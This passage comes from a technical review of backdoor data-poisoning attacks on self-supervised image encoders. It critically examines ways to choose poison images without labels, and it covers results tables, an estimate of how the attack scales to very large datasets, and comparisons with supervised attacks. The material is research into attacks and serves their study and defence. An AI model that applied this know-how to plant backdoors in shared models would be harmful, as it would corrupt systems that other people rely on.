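If that is right, a poison set should resemble the whole class. A set of trucks that are all red and seen from the left has a CCR of 100% but may tie the trigger mainly to trucks like those. This would fit the CTRL experiments, in which a random draw from the target class worked better than the class's most central images. Contrastive selection would then have a weakness, because its score rises with distance from the hard negatives, which include images of the same class. Wang and colleagues did not measure how varied their poison sets were.

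The choice of images also matters in supervised clean-label attacks, even though every poisoned image comes from the target class and the CCR is always 100%. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes how attackers raise the ASR by poisoning "hard" images instead of random ones. This may not carry over to SSL, which lacks the labels that connect even an odd-looking truck to its class in supervised training.

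### Computing cost

Once the selection encoder was trained, contrastive selection on CIFAR-10 took 10.2 seconds on one GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card, about one second longer than clustering. Computing the features took most of that time. Wang and colleagues report that the selection step itself took no more than three seconds with either method.

Contrastive selection scales worse than K-means, though. In each round, K-means compares every image with K centroids, or 450,000 comparisons for 45,000 images and ten clusters. Contrastive selection compares every image with every other, or about two billion comparisons. Doubling the dataset doubles the work for one round of K-means but quadruples it for contrastive selection. At four bytes per number, the similarity matrix takes 8 gigabytes for CIFAR-10, 55 for ImageNet-100 and 1,000 for the 500,000 images of CEM500K. A program can avoid storing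 the matrix by processing a few rows at a time and keeping one score per image, but it still has to compute every entry.

Current training sets are much larger. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-supervised encoder from Meta with 7 billion parameters. According to *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), DINOv3 was trained on 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion, while DINOv2 used 142 million. The table extrapolates from the three seconds for CIFAR-10, scaling the time with the square of the dataset size. The figures are rough, assume one graphics card of the same type, and ignore differences in feature vector length.

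| Dataset | Images | Estimated time for the selection step |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, encoder's share | 45,000 | 3 seconds |
| CEM500K | 500,000 | 6 minutes |
| DINOv2's training set | 142 million | 1 year |
| DINOv3's training set | 1,689 million | 130 years |

An attacker could divide the work among many graphics cards or replace the exact search with an approximate one. *The Faiss library* (2024), which documents a widely used program for similarity search, notes that comparing every item with every other becomes too slow on large datasets and recommends approximate search where small differences in distance do not matter. In *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs*, Johnson, Douze and Jégou (2017) linked each of 95 million images to its nearest neighbors in 35 minutes, and did the same for a billion vectors in under 12 hours with four graphics cards.

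Those times do not transfer directly, because contrastive selection requires unusually long lists of neighbors. At a poison rate of 0.6%, the budget for a dataset of 142 million images is about 850,000 images, so computing the score requires finding the 1.7 million nearest neighbors of every anchor. Still, similarity search on this scale is already used to build datasets. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* describes a training set of 161 million images, most of them retrieved from a pool of about two billion by their similarity to chosen examples. The amount of computation alone is therefore unlikely to rule out the method on large collections, but nobody appears to have tested whether an approximate version would still find a good poison set.

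### What still varies without random starting points

Contrastive selection has no random starting points, so it always returns the same poison set for the same features. This removes the risk of an unlucky K-means run, but it also means that an attacker with unsuitable features cannot get a better set by running the selection again.

The features depend on the selection encoder. Wang and colleagues repeated the selection on CIFAR-10 with four encoders and used each poison set to attack a SimCLR model.

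| Selection encoder | CCR, contrastive | ASR, contrastive | CCR, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.41% | 88.21% | 86.93% |
| MoCo v2 | 95.37% | 86.52% | 94.63% |
| BYOL | 88.15% | 97.24% | 97.37% |
| Barlow Twins | 65.44% | 59.16% | 83.04% |

The CCR of the contrastive sets varies by 30 points across encoders. With Barlow Twins, about a third of the poison set came from outside the main class, although clustering found a fairly pure group in the same features. Contrastive selection gave the purer set with two encoders, and clustering did with the other two. The main class can also change with the encoder and selection method. Some pairs of poison sets had the same main class and overlapped by 74%, while others had different main classes and no images in common.

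Encoder training is also random because the initial weights and image crops are random. Two SimCLR encoders trained on the same images could therefore produce different poison sets. Wang and colleagues ran K-means ten times but report only one contrastive set per encoder, so we don't know how much contrastive selection varies between training runs. Retraining the selection encoder several times and comparing the CCRs would measure this variation without training any victim models.

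## Results against random poisoning and label-aware attacks

Wang and colleagues kept the patch and the budget fixed and changed only the poison set, to measure how much the choice of images matters. Both no-label methods clearly beat random poisoning in most tests. How close they came to the label-aware attack depended on the dataset and which class the attack happened to hit.

### The experiment

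The main victim models were SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and Barlow Twins, each with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the encoders trained for 500 passes over the unlabeled nine tenths of the images, and the linear probes trained for 100 passes over the labeled tenth. On ImageNet-100, the encoders trained for 300 passes and the probes for 50, with the same split.

On CIFAR-10, at the default budget of 2,700 images (6%), the CCR was 10.70% for the random sets, 86.93% for the clustering sets, and 90.41% for the contrastive sets. On ImageNet-100, at the default budget of about 700 images (0.6%), it was 1.71% for the random sets, 94.30% for the clustering sets, and 99.72% for the contrastive sets.

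These CCRs are identical for every victim, so Wang and colleagues apparently made one poison set per method and dataset and reused it throughout. The results therefore show how different victims respond to the same few poison sets. They are much weaker evidence of how the selection methods would perform if an attacker repeated the selection with a new encoder.

### CIFAR-10

The last column is clean accuracy minus poison accuracy, in percentage points.

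| Victim | Selection | Clean accuracy | Poison accuracy | ASR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Random | 86.90% | 68.54% | 14.93% | 18.36 |
| SimCLR | Clustering | 86.97% | 11.02% | 98.80% | 75.95 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 86.43% | 19.59% | 88.21% | 66.84 |
| MoCo v2 | Random | 87.89% | 79.52% | 9.02% | 8.37 |
| MoCo v2 | Clustering | 87.63% | 41.35% | 44.00% | 46.28 |
| MoCo v2 | Contrastive | 87.65% | 41.03% | 62.07% | 46.62 |
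| BYOL | Random | 90.47% | 85.56% | 6.12% | 4.91 |
| BYOL | Clustering | 89.93% | 47.71% | 47.87% | 42.22 |
| BYOL | Contrastive | 90.21% | 54.94% | 41.35% | 35.27 |
| Barlow Twins | Random | 85.38% | 75.33% | 12.22% | 10.05 |
| Barlow Twins | Clustering | 86.10% | 40.26% | 19.66% | 45.84 |
| Barlow Twins | Contrastive | 85.55% | 42.97% | 44.30% | 42.58 |

Random poisoning gave an ASR of 6% to 15%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. With the other two poison sets, the victim models lost 35 to 76 percentage points of accuracy on triggered images.

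Clean accuracy hardly depended on the poison set. For each victim, the three values lie within 0.8 points of each other. The table has no encoder trained on unpoisoned data, so it doesn't show whether poisoning itself lowers accuracy. Saha and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 encoders. Averaged over ten attacks, accuracy on clean images was 50.1% with poisoning and 49.9% without it, so a user who checks only clean accuracy would not notice the attack.

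SimCLR was affected most. After training on the clustering set, which came from one of the good K-means runs, it assigned 98.80% of triggered images from the other nine classes to a single class. Its poison accuracy was 11.02%, close to the 10% that a perfect attack would produce.

Barlow Twins responded differently to the same set. Its ASR was only 19.66%, although its accuracy on triggered images fell to 40.26%. The two measures together show where the errors went. With C classes of equal size, the share of all errors that fall into the most frequent wrong class is

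$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR} \cdot (1 - 1/C)}{1 - \text{poison accuracy}}$$

For Barlow Twins with clustering, this is 0.1966 · 0.9 / 0.5974, or about 30%. With the contrastive set it is 70%, and for SimCLR with clustering it is almost 100%. The clustering set made Barlow Twins fail on triggered images about as often as the contrastive set did, but spread the errors over more classes. An attacker who only wants the model to fail has no reason to prefer the contrastive set here.

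### ImageNet-100

On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues also attacked DINO and MoCo v3, but without a random baseline.

| Victim | Selection | Clean accuracy | Poison accuracy | ASR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Random | 61.96% | 58.54% | 1.17% | 3.42 |
| SimCLR | Clustering | 62.16% | 34.74% | 40.30% | 27.42 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 61.48% | 19.34% | 74.46% | 42.14 |
| MoCo v2 | Random | 70.74% | 67.90% | 0.91% | 2.84 |
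| MoCo v2 | Clustering | 71.24% | 59.38% | 12.26% | 11.86 |
| MoCo v2 | Contrastive | 70.86% | 38.90% | 50.44% | 31.96 |
| BYOL | Random | 67.32% | 53.24% | 6.51% | 14.08 |
| BYOL | Clustering | 67.02% | 51.56% | 23.65% | 15.46 |
| BYOL | Contrastive | 67.22% | 22.90% | 72.38% | 44.32 |
| Barlow Twins | Random | 70.76% | 67.84% | 0.93% | 2.92 |
| Barlow Twins | Clustering | 71.16% | 56.76% | 19.79% | 14.40 |
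| Barlow Twins | Contrastive | 70.10% | 23.18% | 73.85% | 46.92 |
| DINO | Clustering | 43.02% | 23.40% | 21.39% | 19.62 |
| DINO | Contrastive | 44.24% | 15.24% | 55.03% | 29.00 |
| MoCo v3 | Clustering | 71.50% | 46.90% | 36.78% | 24.60 |
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive | 71.34% | 26.46% | 69.79% | 44.88 |

Random poisoning gave an ASR of about 1%, the level of chance, on three of the four victim models that have a baseline. On the fourth, BYOL, the ASR reached 6.51% and accuracy on triggered images fell by 14 points, nearly as much as with clustering-based poisoning.

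This exception weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that both no-label attacks outperform random poisoning by a large margin. For BYOL, clustering did raise the ASR by a large margin, from 6.51% with random poisoning to 23.65%. But the paper defines the attacker's goal as low accuracy on triggered images, and clustering lowered that accuracy by less than two points more than random poisoning did.

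They also write that their methods reach an ASR of around 70% on ImageNet-100. Contrastive selection reached that level with SimCLR, BYOL, Barlow Twins and MoCo v3, but reached 50% with MoCo v2 and 55% with DINO. The ASR for clustering ranged from 12% to 40%.

DINO's poison accuracy of 15.24% is the lowest on this dataset, but its clean accuracy was only 44%. Measured by the drop in accuracy, the contrastive attack on DINO was the weakest of the six. Its ASR of 55% is still far above anything random poisoning achieved on the other victims. The clustering result is less clear, because DINO lost 20 points under that attack and BYOL lost 14 to random poisoning alone. Without a random baseline for DINO, we can't tell how much of its drop came from the choice of images.

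### Clustering against contrastive selection

Wang and colleagues report that contrastive selection outperforms clustering in most cases, but on CIFAR-10 each method had the higher attack success rate on two of the four victims. Clustering led by 11 points on SimCLR and 7 on BYOL, and contrastive selection led by 18 on MoCo v2 and 25 on Barlow Twins. Clustering did better on poison accuracy for every victim except MoCo v2, where contrastive selection led by 0.32 points, or 32 of the 10,000 test images.

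The claim is based on results from ImageNet-100, where contrastive selection did best on all six victims by both measures. Its ASR was 33 to 54 points higher than clustering's.

The contrastive poison set beat the clustering set on all six victims, but every comparison used the same two sets, so the results mainly show that this contrastive set was better than this clustering set. Six wins would be strong evidence for contrastive selection if each had used a new pair of sets. A different K-means run might have chosen another class, and a retrained selection encoder might have changed both sets.

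The sets differed in purity by only about five points (99.72% against 94.30%), which seems too little to explain a gap of 33 points or more. Results from the label-aware attacks suggest another cause.

### How much the labels would have helped

Wang and colleagues used a label-aware attack as the upper reference. For each poison set chosen without labels, they looked up the main class and drew a new set of the same size entirely from that class. They kept the same patch and poison rate and attacked only SimCLR.

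| Dataset and class | ASR, no-label | ASR, label-aware | Poison accuracy, no-label | Poison accuracy, label-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clustering's class | 98.80% | 99.60% | 11.02% | 10.35% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive selection's class | 88.21% | 95.34% | 19.59% | 14.10% |
| ImageNet-100, clustering's class | 40.30% | 53.53% | 34.74% | 30.38% |
| ImageNet-100, contrastive selection's class | 74.46% | 74.99% | 19.34% | 18.62% |

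Wang and colleagues state that contrastive selection comes within one point of the label-aware attack on both ASR and poison accuracy. This is true on ImageNet-100, where the gaps are 0.53 and 0.72 points, but not on CIFAR-10, where they are 7.13 and 5.49 points. Clustering comes closer to the label-aware attack on CIFAR-10, where its ASR is 0.80 points lower, than on ImageNet-100, where it is 13.23 points lower.

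The number of images from wrong classes may not be enough to explain contrastive selection's shortfall on CIFAR-10. Its poison set contained about 259 of them, while the clustering set contained about 353 and came much closer to its own upper reference. However, the two sets targeted different classes, and wrong-class images may weaken the attack less for one class than for another.

Contrastive selection may also pick images that are too similar. In Li and colleagues' CTRL experiments on CIFAR-10, random images did better than central ones on BYOL (62% against 47%) and SimSiam (75% against 68%), as well as on SimCLR. On CIFAR-100, central images did better on two of the three victim models. If the same is true of the patch trigger, this could explain why contrastive selection fell short on the ten-class dataset but hardly at all on the hundred-class one.

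The comparison is loose, though, because the poisoned fractions differ. CTRL poisoned about a tenth of the class, so its central images could differ greatly from a random draw. When the attacker takes 60% of a class, any two selections must share at least a third of their images. A direct test would compare the 2,700 most similar images of one known class with a random 2,700 from the same class.

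### How much depends on the class

The two label-aware attacks on ImageNet-100 differed only in which class they used, yet their ASRs were 21 points apart. Either the class that contrastive selection chose is easier to attack, or the two training runs differed widely by chance.

This affects the comparison between the selection methods. On SimCLR, contrastive selection beat clustering by 34.16 points of ASR. Had both methods chosen perfectly pure sets from the classes they hit, the label-aware results suggest that a gap of 21.46 points would have remained. The other 12.70 points reflect how far each method fell short of the label-aware attack on its own class:

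$$\underbrace{74.46 - 40.30}_{34.16} = \underbrace{(74.99 - 53.53)}_{21.46 \text{ (class)}} + \underbrace{(53.53 - 40.30) - (74.99 - 74.46)}_{12.70 \text{ (selection)}}$$

By this estimate, the class accounts for nearly two thirds of contrastive selection's advantage, and about three quarters for poison accuracy. These proportions are rough because the estimate is based on four single training runs.

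Contrastive selection may deserve some credit for the class it chose, because it looks for a tight group with a gap around it, and classes like that could be easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, however, the class it chose was slightly harder to attack than the one clustering chose (95.34% against 99.60%). With one example for this idea and one against it, the question is open. Running the label-aware attack on all hundred classes and comparing the results with the contrastive scores would help to answer it.

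Saha and colleagues still found a wide spread between classes when they trained their probe on 10% of the labels, the same share used here. With BYOL as the victim, the ASR ranged from 11% for pickup trucks to 86% for gas masks. However, they paired each class with its own patch, so some of the spread may come from the patches.

A target class that is easy to attack in one victim can be hard to attack in another. Saha and colleagues used the same patch throughout and, with tabby cats as the target, counted 1,369 false positives for MoCo v2, 2,514 for BYOL and 156 for MSF. With ambulances as the target, they counted 72 for MoCo v2, 429 for BYOL and 2,908 for MSF. The label-aware results for SimCLR therefore cannot show how much of the gap between clustering and contrastive selection on the other five victims comes from the target class.

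### Why the victims differ

On CIFAR-10, the same clustering set gave an ASR of 99% with SimCLR and 20% with Barlow Twins. Wang and colleagues do not explain such differences. Dai and colleagues describe the plain patch attack as not very sensitive to the victim's training method, so a gap this wide is surprising.

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) offers one possible reason, though it studies a different kind of poisoning. The attacker adds faint, optimized noise to every training image to make the encoder perform badly in ordinary use. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 92% to 45%, while MoCo v2 and BYOL kept 55% and 57%. The paper attributes their resistance to the momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the main encoder. The noise has to make two views of an image look alike to both networks, which is harder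 than fooling one.

This fits some of the backdoor results. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR lost more accuracy than MoCo v2 and BYOL with every poison set. With the contrastive set on ImageNet-100, the two victims without a momentum encoder, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, had the highest ASR. But BYOL, which has one, was within about two points of them, and Barlow Twins had the lowest ASR on CIFAR-10 with clustering, so the momentum encoder can at most be part of the explanation.

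The same study suggests that the attacker's choice of encoder could matter. Noise optimized against SimCLR separately for each image lost most of its effect when the victim used another method, leaving MoCo v2 with 82% accuracy and BYOL with 85%. Noise shared by all images of a class transferred well and left all three victims at 67% or 68%. A fixed patch is more like this shared noise.

Wang and colleagues selected the poison sets with SimCLR, which could favor the attack on victims trained with SimCLR. But sets selected with MoCo v2 or BYOL worked about as well against those victims, so an attacker doesn't need to use SimCLR for selection to attack a SimCLR victim. They didn't test whether a set selected with BYOL would work better against a BYOL victim.

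The table compares the contrastive results with other teams' label-aware patch attacks, so readers can check whether any ranking of the victims is stable. The figures for Saha and colleagues are averages over ten class-patch pairs, with the probe trained on 10% of the labels.

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues, contrastive selection | 88% | 62% | 41% |
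| CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues, known class | 69% | 68% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues, known class | 33% | – | 46% |
| ImageNet-100 | Wang and colleagues, contrastive selection | 74% | 50% | 72% |
| ImageNet-100 | Chen and colleagues, known class | 34% | 51% | 70% |
| ImageNet-100 | Saha and colleagues, known class | – | 12% | 38% |
| ImageNet-100 | Li and colleagues, known class | 10% | – | 8% |

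BYOL is more vulnerable than MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 in all three studies that tested both. SimCLR is the most vulnerable victim in both experiments by Wang and colleagues but the least vulnerable in the ImageNet-100 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues give a label-aware reference only for SimCLR, and because its ranking varies, those results may be a poor guide to the other victims.

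On MoCo v2 and BYOL, the no-label attack came within six points of the label-aware attack by Chen and colleagues on both datasets. This is indirect evidence that good selection can replace labels on victims other than SimCLR. Chen and colleagues used similar budgets, about 2,500 and 650 poisoned images, but larger patches, 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 instead of 3 by 3. The target classes may also have differed, so the close agreement could be a coincidence.

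### What the patch does by itself

Any patch can cause mistakes, even in a model without a backdoor, because it covers part of the object and makes the image look unusual. Researchers measure this effect by training an encoder on clean data and testing it on triggered images. Wang and colleagues report no such test, so some of the accuracy loss in their tables could come from the patch alone.

With random poisoning, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.90% on clean images and 68.54% on triggered ones. An 18-point drop is large for a patch that covers less than 1% of the image. Either a clean SimCLR encoder would also fail on many of these triggered images, or random poisoning taught the encoder to react to the patch.

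By the formula above, about 43% of the errors fell into one class, compared with roughly a tenth if all classes were equally likely. The patch may resemble something typical of that class, or the random poison set may have weakly linked the patch to it. Ordinary confusion between similar classes could also contribute. Comparing the results with those from a clean encoder would help separate these possibilities.

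Wang and colleagues plotted the features of 100 triggered test images for a clean encoder, one poisoned at random and one poisoned using contrastive selection. The first two encoders scattered the images among the classes, while the third placed most of them in a single class. This supports the claim that contrastive selection creates a consistent backdoor, but the plot doesn't show accuracies.

Saha and colleagues provide an approximate control for ImageNet-100. With probes trained on 10% of the labels, adding a patch to the test images reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 57.5% for their clean MoCo v2 encoder and from 72.9% to 66.4% for their clean BYOL encoder. The patch thus lowered accuracy by about five to seven points without any poisoning. It covered about 5% of the image, compared with 3% for the patch used by Wang and colleagues.

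The patch alone could explain the loss of about three points that Wang and colleagues measured after random poisoning on SimCLR, MoCo v2 and Barlow Twins. It is less likely to explain BYOL's 14-point loss, which is twice what Saha and colleagues found with a larger patch. BYOL may have learned something from the random poison set.

Saha and colleagues tested random poisoning with five patches and measured an average loss of about five points in accuracy on triggered images, mostly because of one patch. With that patch, accuracy was 16 points below that of a clean model. Another patch caused no loss, and the other three caused losses of between two and four points. Results from a single patch can therefore make random poisoning look harmless or fairly effective, and Wang and colleagues used only one patch per dataset in their main tables.

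The missing control matters less for comparing poison sets, because all of them used the same patch. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy on triggered images was 57.5 points lower with the clustering set than with the random one, and 49 points lower with the contrastive set. These differences are a better measure of what selection adds than the full 76-point drop that Wang and colleagues highlight (they print 75.85, but their table gives 75.95).

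### How much the results might vary

Each figure in the main tables is a single value with no measure of spread. The size of the test set puts a lower limit on the uncertainty. For an ASR p measured on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.745 and the 4,950 ImageNet-100 validation images outside the target class, the standard error is about 0.6 points. The 0.53-point gap between contrastive selection and the label-aware attack corresponds to 26 images and is too small to show which attack is better.

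Differences between training runs add to this and are probably larger. A new run changes the initial weights and the random crops, and the attacker could also draw different images or target another class. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) used the same ten pairs of class and patch as Saha and colleagues, which at least covers different classes. Wang and colleagues tested one or two classes per dataset in their main experiments.

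Fitting the victim's probe on more labels can also raise the ASR. When Saha and colleagues trained MSF on poisoned pictures of geese, a probe fitted on 1% of the labels produced 607 false positives (an ASR of 12%), and a probe fitted on 10% produced 3,379 (68%). With MoCo v2 and poisoned pictures of Rottweilers, the same increase in labels raised the ASR from 9% to 26%.

Most of the gaps between random poisoning and contrastive selection are too large for this kind of variation to erase. On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection raised the ASR by at least 49 points on every victim with a random baseline. The ranking of clustering and contrastive selection on CIFAR-10 is much less certain. Repeating each attack with several selection encoders, and training several victims on each poison set, would show how much of that ranking is due to chance.

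## Other factors that decide how strong the attack is

Most of the results so far come from one setup, which used SimCLR features to select the images to poison, a small patch as the trigger and a budget of 60% of one class. Wang and colleagues also varied these choices, mainly on CIFAR-10, and some changes changed the ASR by tens of percentage points. Studies of other backdoor attacks also raise the questions of whether the poisoned images should resemble each other at all and whether poisoning several classes at once helps the attacker.

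### The selection encoder

Wang and colleagues selected poison sets with four different encoders and used each set to attack a SimCLR victim on CIFAR-10.

| Selection encoder | ASR, clustering | Poison accuracy, clustering | ASR, contrastive | Poison accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 98.80% | 11.02% | 88.21% | 19.59% |
| MoCo v2 | 94.44% | 14.74% | 86.52% | 21.67% |
| BYOL | 92.50% | 16.19% | 97.24% | 12.36% |
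| Barlow Twins | 84.80% | 21.29% | 59.16% | 39.15% |

The paper describes the four encoders as "comparably effective", which is fair for clustering, where the ASR varies by 14 points. With contrastive selection, the ASR varies by 38 points, from 97.24% with BYOL features to 59.16% with Barlow Twins features, and the CCR falls to 65.44% with the latter. All eight poison sets still achieved a far higher ASR than the random set's 14.93%.

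Barlow Twins is generally almost as good an encoder as SimCLR, with clean accuracy only one or two points lower in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. K-means also found a fairly pure group in its features, so the problem may be how contrastive selection looks for the group. Contrastive selection ranks images by dot products. SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL train by raising the cosine similarity between two views, which is the dot product of vectors scaled to length 1. Barlow Twins instead compares each component across a batch, so dot products between its features may be less informative. This explanation is a guess from how the methods work. With only one poison set per encoder, an unlucky training run could also be the cause.

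### The poison rate

With SimCLR as the victim, Wang and colleagues varied the poison rate on CIFAR-10 from 2% (900 images) to 10% (4,500 images). The ASR stayed above 50% throughout for both clustering and contrastive selection. Clustering did better between 3% and 6%. At high rates, contrastive selection reached nearly 100%, while clustering got worse.

Class size helps explain this. A budget of 4,500 images equals one whole class, and it is also the average cluster size when there are ten clusters. Under the smallest-cluster rule, the chosen cluster must therefore be at least as large as a class, and any excess must come from other classes.

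Contrastive selection, however, benefits from a budget close to the class size. In the simplified model, where all images in a class are equally similar, raising the budget from 2,700 to 4,500 images multiplies the score by five. At 900 images, the class boundary no longer affects the score, but the compact group that the rule then favors can still be pure. Wang and colleagues report that the CCR stayed relatively high over the whole range.

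Changing the budget can also change the main class, so the effect of the rate is hard to separate from the effect of the class. The lowest rate, 2%, is twice the rate Dai and colleagues used to compare label-aware attacks. On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues report results only for the default rate of 0.6%.

### A blended trigger

The choice of images matters less with the Blend trigger, the faint Hello Kitty overlay, than with the patch if the attacker only wants the model to fail.

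| Selection | Clean accuracy | Poison accuracy | ASR | Share of errors in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.52% | 47.71% | 26.57% | 46% |
| Clustering | 86.25% | 30.25% | 71.26% | 92% |
| Contrastive | 85.91% | 30.19% | 73.81% | 95% |

The last column is calculated from the ASR and poison accuracy for ten equal classes. With random poisoning, accuracy was already 39 points lower on triggered images than on clean ones, compared with 18 points for the patch. Choosing the images by clustering or contrastive similarity lowered accuracy on triggered images by only another 17 or 18 points, compared with 49 or more for the patch on SimCLR. The choice mainly changed which wrong classes the model predicted. The most frequent wrong class accounted for fewer than half of the errors with the random set and more than nine tenths with the selected sets.

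As with the patch, it is unclear how much of this 39-point loss comes from the trigger, which here changes every pixel, and how much comes from random poisoning. Wang and colleagues do not report testing a clean encoder on blended images.

This control was useful in Saha and colleagues' Rottweiler experiment with MoCo v2, where the patch lowered a clean encoder's accuracy from 49.90% to 46.38%. The backdoored encoder also scored 49.90% on clean images, but only 35.10% on patched ones. The patch alone accounts for about 3.5 of the 14.8 points lost, and the poisoning accounts for the rest.

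### A victim with a different task

Wang and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives a change of task by evaluating encoders trained on poisoned ImageNet-100 images on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes differ from the original hundred. They measured only accuracy because the attacker's main class may have no counterpart in CIFAR-10.

| Attack on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Poison accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost |
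|---|---|---|---|
| No-label, contrastive | 68.02% | 45.84% | 22.18 |
| Label-aware | 69.49% | 47.79% | 21.70 |

The two attacks worked about equally well, since the trigger lowered both encoders' accuracy by about 22 points. Wang and colleagues point out that the no-label attack gives the lower poison accuracy, but most of that two-point difference arises because its encoder was already 1.5 points less accurate on clean images.

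It is less clear how much of this loss the choice of images caused, because the comparison includes neither a random poison set nor a clean encoder. On ImageNet-100, random poisoning caused a loss of 3 to 14 points depending on the victim, and the loss might be larger or smaller on the new task. The result supports the claim that a no-label attack transfers about as well as a label-aware one, but it doesn't show how much either gains over random poisoning.

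### Spreading the poison set out

Both no-label methods select images that resemble each other. In supervised learning, where the attacker can change labels, selecting dissimilar images works very well. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection (DFCS), which spreads the poison set over as many kinds of image as possible.

DFCS also uses K-means. The attacker removes the target class from the dataset, computes features for the remaining images with a public encoder (DINOv3 by default), and scales them to length 1. K-means then sorts them into as many clusters as there are images in the budget. From each cluster the attacker takes the image nearest the centroid, adds the trigger, and changes its label to the target class. With a budget of 20, the poison set has one image from each of 20 clusters, whereas clustering selection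 would take all 20 from a single cluster.

The aim is to leave no large group of images without a similar image in the poison set. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidate images, P the poison set and $h_i$ the scaled features of image i, the coverage error is

$$\Delta(P) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \min_{s \in P} \lVert h_i - h_s \rVert^2$$

Each candidate contributes its squared distance to the nearest poisoned image. For example, if six images lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and we ignore the scaling, poisoning the images at 1 and 11 gives an average squared distance of 0.67. Poisoning those at 0 and 1 gives 50.5, because no image in the group on the right is poisoned.

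Yang and colleagues tested DFCS on three datasets with a patch and a blended trigger, and trained each victim model with labels. They ran every attack five times, and DFCS had an average ASR of 96.30%, compared with 83.4% for random images. On CIFAR-10 with the patch, 20 poisoned images out of 50,000 gave an ASR of 98.32%, and even 20 random images gave 81.22%. By contrast, 2,700 random images gave an ASR of at most 15% in the main no-label experiments on CIFAR-10. The patches and training methods differ, but a gap this large suggests that false labels make the attack much stronger.

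The best poison sets contained typical images of many different kinds, so variety alone does not explain the gain. When Yang and colleagues replaced K-means with k-center, which minimizes the largest distance from any image to the poison set, the ASR fell to about 51%. They suggest that k-center picks its few images from sparsely populated regions. Taking a random image from each cluster instead of the most central one lowered the ASR by 7.4 points.

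DFCS is also much less sensitive to the selection encoder than the no-label attack. With five encoders, its average ASR on CIFAR-10 with the patch ranged from about 95.5% to 98.3%. This is probably because DFCS still works when the encoder doesn't separate similar classes well. If the encoder mixes up cats and dogs, DFCS can use an image of either from the mixed cluster, but contrastive selection produces a poison set without a single main class.

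Like contrastive selection, DFCS evaluates images as a group. Yang and colleagues argue that ranking images one by one tends to pick near-duplicates. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found a related problem in backdoor attacks on language models, where choosing examples by adding up their individual scores can weaken the attack.

### Unusual images from a known class

Variety can also help an attacker who leaves the labels alone. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, consider someone who supplies all the images of one class and knows nothing about the others. This attacker adds the trigger to "hard" images that look unlike the rest of the class. For an image x, the score is the average distance to its k nearest neighbors $x_1, \dots, x_k$ within the class:

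$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( 1 - \mathrm{sim}(g(x), g(x_j)) \right)$$

Here g is a public encoder, and k is 50 by default. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. A truck photographed from an odd angle might score high, while an ordinary truck with many close neighbors scores low.

The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned 10% of the target class, or 500 images, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 with labels. SIG is a faint wave pattern over the whole image.

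| Trigger | Random images of the class | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 45.01% | 91.68% |
| Blend | 37.55% | 52.90% |
| SIG | 60.54% | 80.59% |

The gain was smaller in some other settings. On a traffic-sign dataset, for example, hard images raised the patch's ASR only from 5.80% to 10.91%. The easiest images, which are the most typical, can make a very poor poison set. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and Narcissus, an attack that optimizes the trigger, the ASR was 13.06% for the easiest images, 56.16% for random ones, and 89.65% for the hardest.

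Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary truck already looks like a truck, so the model can predict the label without the trigger. An odd truck is harder to recognize, which makes the trigger the easier clue. DFCS goes further by using pictures of a different class altogether, which point to the wrong label.

### Why similar images matter more without labels

In supervised learning, the label connects every poisoned image to the target class, so the images can differ as much as the attacker likes. Their variety prevents the model from relying on anything except the trigger to predict the label. Self-supervised learning has no labels, so only the content of the poisoned images can connect the trigger to a class, and that content needs to be mostly the same across the images.

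This contrast is an inference from separate experiments, because neither Yang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested their selection methods on a victim trained without labels. But the contrast fits the argument against random poisoning, which is that when the images come from many classes, their effects on how the model represents the trigger largely cancel out. With false labels, the same images would all train the model to associate the trigger with the target class.

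Li and colleagues compared backdoors in supervised and contrastive learning. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, sometimes to zero within a few passes through the data. In contrastive training, both fell at a similar pace. They conclude that a supervised model learns the trigger separately from what the images show, while a contrastive model learns the two together.

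The CTRL experiments are the closest direct test. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a poison set spread across the target class did much worse than a random draw from that class, the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues found with labels. This is weak evidence, though, because results on CIFAR-100 were mixed, and the most central images also did worse than the random draw on CIFAR-10. The inference therefore applies only to keeping the poison set within one class, not to how similar the images within that class should be.

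### Poisoning several classes at once

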